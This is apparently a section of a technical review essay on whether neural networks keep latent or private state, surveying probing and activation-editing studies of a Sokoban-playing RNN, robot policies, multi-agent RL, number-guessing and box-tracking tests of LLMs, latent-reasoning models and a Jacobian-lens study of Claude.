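In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network on 10 × 10 levels with four boxes. The network sees the whole board at every step, so the proposed latent state is a plan for future moves rather than a memory of things it can no longer see.

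The network benefits from extra time, which is one reason to expect that it has a plan. When the researchers made it wait for six steps at the start, it solved an additional 4.7% of levels. The board did not change during the wait, so the improvement must come from further computation in the hidden state. Using probes, the researchers also found longer and more accurate chains of future box movements during the wait.

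The probes, which follow a design by Bush and colleagues, read each square's activations and predict what will happen there, such as which way a box will next move from it. For a probe with weights p and a hidden state h, the edit was

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖².

The edit is the smallest change that raises the probe's score to α. Adding a fixed multiple of p instead made the agent move at random. Taufeeque and colleagues applied the edit at every step and checked whether the agent did what the edited probe predicted. They tried several values of α and reported the best.

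| What the probe predicts | Probe's F1 score | Edits that worked | At least one alternative worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The player's direction and the next box were fairly easy to decode, but editing them rarely changed what the agent did. Editing box directions with the same procedure had a much larger effect, so it is unlikely that just any large edit would have produced the result.

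The researchers noticed that edits did not make the agent push a box into a position from which the box obviously could never reach a target. They therefore also counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, which raised the score for boxes to 77.8%. But three independent attempts, each with a 43.7% chance of success, would produce at least one success 82% of the time, so the higher figure is not evidence that unsolvable positions explain most of the failures.

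An edited plan also did not always last. On an almost empty level, the researchers edited the box directions for four steps and the agent followed them. When the editing stopped, the agent switched to a simpler path with fewer turns. The network could still see the board, so it could work out a new plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the plan becomes a move. In the last recurrent layer, they found four channels, one for each possible move. They replaced the network's final layers, which accept only 10 × 10 boards, with a seven-parameter rule that mostly averages readings of the next move across the board. The altered network solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger in both dimensions. This supports their view that the final layers do little more than decode a move that earlier layers have already determined. They consider the evidence that the network uses a plan conclusive, but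 they found very little evidence that it searches by comparing several plans and choosing the best.

### An edit that lasts

The velocity edit in Chen and Liu's recurrent world model, described in the previous section, had a more lasting effect. The model received no new observations during the 12 steps after the edit, so nothing in its input could restore the original velocity.

To predict where the network would carry the edit, Chen and Liu used a linear approximation. For a small initial change δ₀, the predicted change after k steps is

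δₖ ≈ Jₖ₋₁ … J₁J₀δ₀,

where each J is a matrix that describes how small changes in the hidden state affect the next one during the unedited run. Applying the same matrices to the four directions of the original edit gives a subspace that moves with the run. Even after 12 steps, this moving subspace contained 87.8% to 98.3% of the actual change, and the original one only 1.4% to 10.6%. A random four-dimensional subspace of the 192-number state would contain about 2% of a random change. These percentages come from the same 1,024 cases that Chen and Liu used to fit the edit, so they may be slightly optimistic.

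They also tested whether the predicted change was enough to affect behaviour. At later steps, they restarted the model from the unedited hidden state plus the predicted change, leaving out the rest of the actual change. The restarted model kept a substantial part of the edit's effect on its future predictions. The result also held for an LSTM. However, they based that edit on the hidden state the LSTM reached after observing the altered velocity, which makes the test easier.

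A small edit can therefore still have its intended effect after it has spread through a much larger state. The four dimensions were enough to change one velocity, but the model used its full hidden state to predict what happened next. Chen and Liu acknowledge that the result does not mean the network's whole state is small.

### Robot policies that hardly use the past

In *Present but Not Remembered* (July 2026), Liao and Cao examined three models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They asked separately whether a model's activations contained information about the previous image, whether that information affected the model's action, and whether changing it could steer the action.

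For the first question, they trained linear probes to recover the previous scene. Consecutive images are very similar, so they also removed everything that a probe could predict from the current image and tried to recover only the remainder. The table gives the share of variation explained (R²):

| Model | Previous scene | Part not predictable from the current image |
|---|---|---|
| Octo-Small | 0.389 | 0.019 |
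| Octo-Base | 0.362 | 0.015 |
| CronusVLA | 0.142 | −0.011 |

Octo-Small's 0.019 was the best of 81 probe configurations. Almost all of what the ordinary probe finds about the past is also in the present, so its score alone would overstate how much the models remember. Liao and Cao acknowledge that the models might still store something more abstract, such as progress through the task, which these probes would miss.

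To measure how much Octo-Small uses the previous image, the researchers replaced its activations for that image with those from another recording and measured how far the action changed. Octo-Small's actions involve random sampling, so even replacing the activations with themselves moved the action by about 0.15, which the researchers subtracted. At layer 4, the effect was 0.043 larger when the current image was completely black than when it was clear (95% interval 0.016 to 0.069). Blurring the current image or hiding part of it did not significantly change the effect.

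Liao and Cao conclude that Octo-Small uses history only when the present is almost entirely missing. But a difference of zero between two conditions means only that the model relies on history equally in both, so it could be using history in both. CronusVLA's actions, for example, depended on the previous image when the current one was clear, and depended on it less when the current one was black.

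The two models also responded differently to injected history, although neither had much decodable information that was unique to the past. CronusVLA's actions moved towards those of the recording that supplied the injected activations. When Octo-Small's current image was black, restoring activations from the clear previous image did not repair its actions.

The test recordings limit what we can infer about other tasks. They came from demonstrations in which the current image nearly determines the right action, so a model had little to gain from remembering. Similarly, if we tested a tracker in the two-condition process only after a 0, the last digit would already reveal the condition, and the even/odd bit would seem unnecessary.

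### Decoding a partner's intention

*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a small 2026 experiment, found a state that a probe could read but an injection could not control. Two agents started at the bottom of a 9 × 7 grid and had to reach separate goals through three narrow corridors. Each knew its own goal but not its partner's, and they lost points if they collided.

A linear probe on one agent's hidden state predicted which corridor its partner would take. The probe's F1 score rose from 0.344 at the start, no better than chance, to 0.903 by step five. Its accuracy at step four was 75.5%. The partner's visible position may explain some of this performance, since an agent that has moved towards the left corridor will probably enter it. A probe on the positions alone would show how much the hidden state added. The experimenter also notes that both agents used the same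 network weights, so the probe might have detected something about the shared policy rather than an inference about the partner.

The experimenter then added the probe's direction for one corridor to the hidden state during an episode. The immediate action probabilities changed slightly, but the agent's longer route did not change. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector, by a factor of 1.35.

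In a later experiment with the cooking game Overcooked, injecting a direction associated with dishes reduced the team's score by 20 points. The experimenter could not tell whether the injection had changed what the agent represented about dishes or simply disrupted its behaviour.

### Why a failed injection does not prove that the state is unused

An injection tests one change of a particular size at a particular place and time. According to its author, the partner experiment may have used the wrong direction, because the direction that best predicts a variable need not be the one the policy uses. Suppose a network for the two-condition process stores the even/odd bit in two activations but uses only the first. A probe could read the bit perfectly from the second, but changing that activation would have no effect, even though the network depends on the bit.

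An edit can also fail because of its timing. Othello-GPT restored a disc after an edit at a single layer, and the Sokoban network made a new plan when the edits stopped. In both cases the model could recompute the state from unedited information. Other edits may come too late. In Octo-Small, replacing history activations had no extra effect from layer 6 onwards, and blocking attention to them gave the same result. Liao and Cao interpret this as the point where the model stops depending on history, but earlier layers may already have copied the useful information to other positions, in which case replacing the originals would no longer have an effect.

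Choosing the strength of an edit is another problem, as the Sokoban experiments showed. After a weak edit, the agent may still act on the old state, while a strong edit can disrupt the agent so much that it moves at random. Testing only one strength, as the partner experiment did, can't show whether the agent doesn't use the state or the strength was badly chosen.

Sometimes the state is irrelevant to the choice of action. For example, an agent with its own fixed goal may take the same route whichever corridor its partner chooses, unless the two are about to collide. The injection should therefore target moments when a different belief about the partner would call for a different move. Averaging over whole episodes could hide an effect that occurs only at those moments.

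A failed injection is more informative if a broader one succeeds. In the partner experiment, a researcher could pair two runs in which the agent has the same goal and sees the same current positions, but earlier movements suggest the partner will take different corridors. If swapping the entire hidden state between the runs changes the agent's next move, something in that state affects the move. The researcher could then swap only the part proposed to represent the partner's intention and, separately, everything else. If the first swap has no effect and the second reproduces the full change, the agent probably isn't using the proposed part at that moment.

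## Do language models keep a hidden state or rebuild it from the text?

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate sampling program picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The network draws no random numbers. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the same text produces the same activations in a standard transformer, so chance can affect later steps only through the tokens the sampler picked.

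Most systems cache activations from earlier tokens to avoid computing them again. The cache can hold a summary of the text, such as the even/odd bit, for later steps to use. But rerunning the network on the same text would rebuild the same cache, so the cache can't hold a random choice that no token records. A transformer that generates the two-condition process therefore cannot pick a digit one step early unless it records the choice in a token.

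A language model can hold a choice that follows from the text. For example, a network might compute 7 whenever a user asks it to think of a number, and keep the 7 in its activations without outputting it. The 7 would be latent state but not private state, because the text determines it.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. If users don't see the working, a number the model picks at random there counts as private state, because it doesn't appear in the visible conversation. The number is lost if the system deletes the working between turns.

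### The number-guessing test

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested whether 17 models keep a secret number. The user asks the model to think of a whole number from 1 to n without revealing it, and the model replies, in the same words in every trial, that it has thought of one. The user then asks whether the number is i. The researchers ran 200 separate conversations for each value of i.

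If a model has picked a number x before the question and answers honestly, it says yes only when i = x. Adding up the probabilities over all the questions gives

One test for hidden state asks a model to pick a whole number x from 1 to n without revealing it, then asks in separate copies of the conversation whether the number is 1, 2, and so on up to n. If the model has picked a number and answers truthfully, its probability of saying yes when asked about i, written P(yes | i), equals the probability that it picked i. These probabilities must add up to 1: P(yes | 1) + P(yes | 2) + … + P(yes | n) = P(x = 1) + P(x = 2) + … + P(x = n) = 1. A sum far from 1 is therefore evidence against a stored choice, though a model without one could still produce a sum of 1 by working out each answer from the text.

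For n = 10, eleven of the 17 models had totals of 0.05 or less, and seven of those never output "yes". Three models were close to 1: the smallest LLaMA 3.1 (0.980), the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085) and the largest LLaMA 3.1 (1.195). The other three fell between 0.2 and 0.65. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models never choose a number and instead estimate how likely a guess is to be right.

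A total of 1 would not have shown that a model had stored a number, because answering yes to 7 and no to every other number also gives a total of exactly 1. GPT-4o came close to this pattern when the researchers lowered the temperature to 0.1, which makes the sampler favour the most likely token. It answered yes to 7 in 89.5% of trials, and its total was 0.985.

Another rule passes without favouring any number. The first guess gets a yes with probability 1/10, whatever the number. After k different wrong guesses, the next new guess gets a yes with probability 1/(10 − k), and after a yes every other number gets a no. This produces each transcript with exactly the same probability as a player who picked a number at random, so the rule is a small instance of Zou and Donz's table.

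The fixed wording leaves a standard transformer even less room to pick a number at random. Every trial contained the same text up to the question, so any number in the activations at that point was the same each time. At the normal temperature, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. That variation must have come from sampling the answer.

A low total doesn't prove that nothing was stored either. Suppose a model has settled on a number, wrongly denies it with probability α, and wrongly says yes to each other number with probability β. Then

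total = (1 − α) + (n − 1)β.

A model that has settled on 7 but answers "no" to every question scores zero. It might answer this way because it tends to say "no", or because the user asked it to keep the number secret. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the model answers honestly, but the test can't check this.

The strongest evidence against a stored number comes from changing the range. An honest player with a number in mind would have a total of 1 for every n. GPT-4o's total was 0 for n = 2, 2.18 for n = 3, 2.025 for n = 9 and 0.08 for n = 20. Its total of 1.085 for n = 10 is within sampling error of 1, but looks like a coincidence given the other totals.

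### Twenty questions and a magic trick

In a second test, the model secretly picks an object and answers up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. The researchers ranked 60 objects by volume, length, weight, density or hardness, and ended a trial when no object in their set fitted all the answers. They ran 200 trials each with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in every trial, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and finished 13.5% of its trials without a contradiction.

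Huang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the lack of a stored object, but their control suggests other causes as well. GPT-4o finished only 27.5% of its trials even when they reminded it of the object at every step and gave it the rankings, which removed the need for private memory. An error on about one question in 200 would produce that pass rate.

The scoring rule may also have marked some correct answers as wrong. If the researchers applied it as written, a model that described its object as heavier than a cat and lighter than a bicycle would fail, because nothing in their weight ranking lies between the two, even though many real objects do.

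The third test is a magic trick in which the user asks the model to think of four numbers, repeat the list in its head, and then move and remove numbers in a fixed order. The model sets one number aside during the trick, and the steps guarantee that the last number left matches it. With 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, the doubled list is 12341234, and moving the first digit to the end gives 23412341. Moving the first three digits into the middle then leaves a 1 at both ends. The model sets the first 1 aside, and the remaining steps remove every other number except the 1 at the end.

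Without written reasoning, no model gave matching numbers in more than 26% of 150 trials, and most scored below 6%. Five reasoning models scored between 36% and 100%, with DeepSeek-R1 correct every time. Huang and colleagues see written reasoning as a workaround for the missing internal state. The script supplies the model's earlier replies, none of which contains a number. A reasoning model can therefore choose four numbers at the end and work through all the steps at once, which amounts to rebuilding the state from the text. A model could also pass by naming the same number twice.

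All 17 models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so these scores may be a poor guide to current systems. The argument about random choices still applies to any standard transformer, regardless of its age.

One practical solution is to let the model keep private notes. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) considers tasks in which an agent has to invent a secret and act on it consistently throughout a conversation, which ordinary chat doesn't support. Its agent updates its notes every turn and receives them in the next prompt. The secret word is then private state that the visible conversation doesn't contain, but the network reads it as ordinary text. Researchers could test whether the agent relies on the notes by changing the word between turns and checking whether its answers change to match.

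### Tracking the contents of boxes

A transformer could still keep a running summary of facts that the text does record. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for such a summary using short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists what the boxes contain, describes changes such as putting a watch into Box 1 or removing a jar from Box 2, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

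A model could update a record of every box's contents as it reads, or collect the relevant facts only after the last sentence names a box. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the final "the". In CodeLlama-13B, a language model trained largely on computer code, probes for the location of every object were right for less than 30% of the objects mentioned, against about 12% by chance. Probes that only had to decide whether an object was in the named box were right nearly 90% of the time, against about 50% by chance.

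Tang and colleagues also tested whether the model replays the changes in order as it processes the final token. Replaying them would make the named box's earlier contents easiest to read in earlier layers and its final contents easiest to read in later ones, but both became readable at about the same depth. They conclude that the model collects the relevant facts in parallel once the question is clear.

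A transformer's activations normally encode the whole text, so the information may be present even when a linear probe can't recover it. But the researchers also probed other positions, including the sentences that describe each change, and found no running record there either. Their conclusion also fits Ravulapalli and Chadha's finding that probes recover the original contents of boxes much better than the updated contents.

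Models can behave differently on other tasks. Tang and colleagues contrast their result with *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), in which small models fine-tuned on permutations combined the changes through successive layers. A permutation is a rearrangement, such as swapping two cups in a row of five. A model can combine neighbouring rearrangements first and then combine the results, so it doesn't need a separate layer for each one. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models work differently because the text names every object that is moved, so a model can often find the answer by looking back. In the two-condition process, no single earlier digit gives the answer during a run of 1s.

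#### How the model adds and removes objects

Tang and colleagues traced how the model handles an added object by replacing the outputs of individual attention heads with those from a different text. They found four groups of heads that work in sequence. The first links an object to its box where the text mentions them together. The second operates at the box number in the last sentence, where it attends to the earlier mention of that box and retrieves the object's position. The third passes this position to the final token, and the fourth uses it to find the object and raise the probability of its name.

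An interchange intervention confirmed that the third group passes a position rather than a name. The researchers wrote a second text with different objects and a different sentence order, then copied middle-layer activations at the final token from the second text into the first. The model named the object in the first text that was in the same position as the answer in the second.

Models handle the removal of objects less reliably. When the text describes removing an object, the model appears to attach a "removed" tag to it, which later makes the object's name less likely. Probes found the tag both at the word for the object and at the box number. The researchers then erased the directions the probes had used, one layer at a time. Erasing them at the object made the model name the removed object again, but erasing them at the box number did not, so the evidence supports a causal role only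 for the tag at the object.

A tag on the object doesn't specify which box the object left. Tang and colleagues therefore predicted that removing an object from one box would suppress the same object everywhere, and they tested this in three situations with 300 texts each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left the object out, and how often erasing the tag at the best single layer fixed those failures.

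| Situation | CodeLlama-13B: left out | Repaired | Llama-3.1-70B: left out | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes the object from a box it isn't in | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| The text removes an object, then puts it in another box | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

In the first situation, a reader might assume that the writer had named the wrong box, so leaving the object out is not clearly a mistake. The other two situations are clearer tests. The repair rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best layer after seeing the results, and the last rate covers only about three failures. Still, a mechanism found through interventions predicted errors that the original benchmark could not reveal because it put each object in only one box.

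### Models that pass vectors instead of words

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning without writing it down. In Coconut and CODI, for example, the network uses its final hidden state from one step as the next input, where an ordinary model would use a token. After a fixed number of these latent steps, it returns to writing text.

This doesn't by itself give the model private state. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the preceding text determines every vector. The paper also describes other designs that add random noise when they blend word vectors into the next input. Those designs could in principle hold private state, because a random draw could persist without any token recording it.

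#### Does the content of the vector matter?

Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model, called SWITCH, to decide for itself when to use latent steps. They then interfered with the vectors while it solved problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. The paper's most striking figures come only from problems on which the model had used latent steps and had answered correctly without interference, so normal accuracy is 100% by construction:

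| Change to the latent steps | Accuracy on these problems |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Replace each vector with zeros | 33.3% |
| Replace each vector with a random one of equal length | 90.5% |
| Skip the latent steps | 81.0% |

Yang and colleagues don't state how many problems this covers. The percentages fit 21 problems or a multiple of 21. If there were 21, the random vector led to two fewer correct answers and skipping the steps led to four fewer. These numbers are too small to show which does more harm.

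The researchers conclude that the answer depends on the specific vector the model computes, but the result with random vectors is evidence against that. A random vector contains nothing about the problem, yet the model still answered about nine in ten problems correctly. When the researchers included problems without latent steps or with wrong answers, accuracy was 72% with random vectors, close to the 72.6% this version of the model normally scores. Replacing the vector with zeros probably does so much damage because the network never receives such an input in training. A more informative test would insert a vector from another problem and check whether the answer moved towards that problem's solution.

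Li and colleagues, who traced influence between latent steps in Coconut and CODI, also set single steps to zero. This changed 10% to 20% or more of arithmetic answers in several models, but mostly fewer than 10% of commonsense answers. This suggests that arithmetic relies more on the latent steps, although zeros could disrupt these models too.

#### Stopping the latent steps early

Stopping latent reasoning early avoids introducing unnatural vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, did this with Coconut and CODI models based on GPT-2 Small, which normally take six latent steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models usually gave the same final answer with no latent steps as with all six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 46% of it to reach their final answer on one set and 92% on the other.

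Coconut still scored 98% on the harder puzzles, compared with 76% for a model trained to answer immediately. Since it rarely needed its latent steps, the improvement probably came from how it was trained rather than from any state it carried through those steps.

On arithmetic word problems, the models needed about half to two-thirds of their latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe translated each vector into its ten highest-scoring words or numbers and searched these for a complete correct solution, which could also use numbers from the question. When the model answered correctly, they found one for 93% of problems with Coconut and 71% with CODI. When they searched for solutions to five unrelated problems instead, they found at least one in only 7% and 2% of cases. The vectors seem to encode intermediate results, but this search doesn't show that the model uses them.

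Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested that with patching. They trained a small CODI model on a calculation in which each new value depends on the last:

s_t = s_(t−1) × x_t + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50.

The model receives a starting value x₁ and a list of multipliers, and must give the final value. With two multipliers, x₂ and x₃, it has to compute an intermediate value, s₂. Liang and Pan could read s₂ from all six latent steps. They then changed x₂, which made the answer wrong, and restored activations from the original run. Restoring them at the marker that opens the latent steps recovered every correct answer. Restoring them at the first latent step recovered about 80%, and at the second about 70% in the earlier layers. Restoring them at the other four steps recovered none, even though s₂ was still readable there.

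The last multiplier, x₃, instead influenced the answer through a history bypass, a path that skips the latent steps. After a change to x₃, restoring the latent steps never helped, while restoring the activations just before the answer recovered all the correct answers.

With four or more multipliers, the researchers could reliably find only the last one or two intermediate values. They attribute this partly to the arithmetic, which can make some information about earlier values irrelevant. For example, 3 and 8 leave the same remainder when multiplied by 10 and then divided by 50. When the researchers replaced 50 with a prime number, so that only multiplying by zero lost information, accuracy fell and they could no longer read the intermediate values. The latent steps worked as a step-by-step memory only on short or compressible versions of the task.

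### Unspoken content in Claude

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of concepts that its Claude models hold without writing them. To find these concepts, the researchers measured how a small change in an activation affects the network's final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts. The result for each layer is a matrix J. For an activation h, the "Jacobian lens" gives

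lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh)),

where norm rescales the vector, W turns final activations into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are those that h tends to make the model write, now or later. Each token also corresponds to a direction in the activations, which lets researchers exchange one concept for another and leave the rest unchanged.

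When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. After they replaced soccer with rugby, the model answered "Rugby". This result is partly built into the method, which looks for directions that affect what the model writes.

Questions with an unstated middle step are a harder test. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The lens showed "spider" although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, replacing the middle concept produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

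Exchanging the animal took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than exchanging the answer, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the answer. If the direction for "spider" just contained some of the answer "8", both exchanges should work at the same depth.

The researchers also built directions for the middle concepts without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied each concept. They split each direction into a part that the lens vectors could express, which accounted for about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Exchanging the first part changed the answer on 61% of 90 questions, and exchanging the remainder changed it on 28%. When they exchanged the remainder but held the lens readings at their original values, the answer changed on 6%. This is good evidence that the lens found the part of the representation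 that matters most for these answers. In a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), Neel Nanda replicates some of the study's findings on an open-weight model.

A concept can control one behaviour without affecting another. With Spanish passages, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model was naming the language or continuing the text. Replacing that concept with "French" made the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. The model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, so it must have used some other representation of the language for that task. A researcher who tested only the continuation could have concluded that the model doesn't use the concept shown by the lens.

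A model relies less on this unspoken content when it writes its reasoning down. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token across a wide band of layers, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that required an intermediate step but hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions. Arithmetic accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

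In all these cases the prompt determined the unspoken content, so none of it was private state. Another experiment comes closer to showing private state. The researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations. They added the direction for a concept such as "lightning" to those activations while the model read the user's message, and started its reply for it with a claim to have detected something. In most trials the model then named the planted concept, which it had not mentioned earlier in the reply.

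No token recorded that concept, yet it persisted in the activations and affected a later answer. So the cache can carry a choice that is missing from the text if something puts it there. A researcher did that in this experiment, but in ordinary use a standard transformer has no random process that could. A researcher could also use this method to improve the number-guessing test, by swapping one number for another while the model acknowledges the request and then checking which number it gives. The lens may need improvement first, because swaps of number words were among the least successful in the study.
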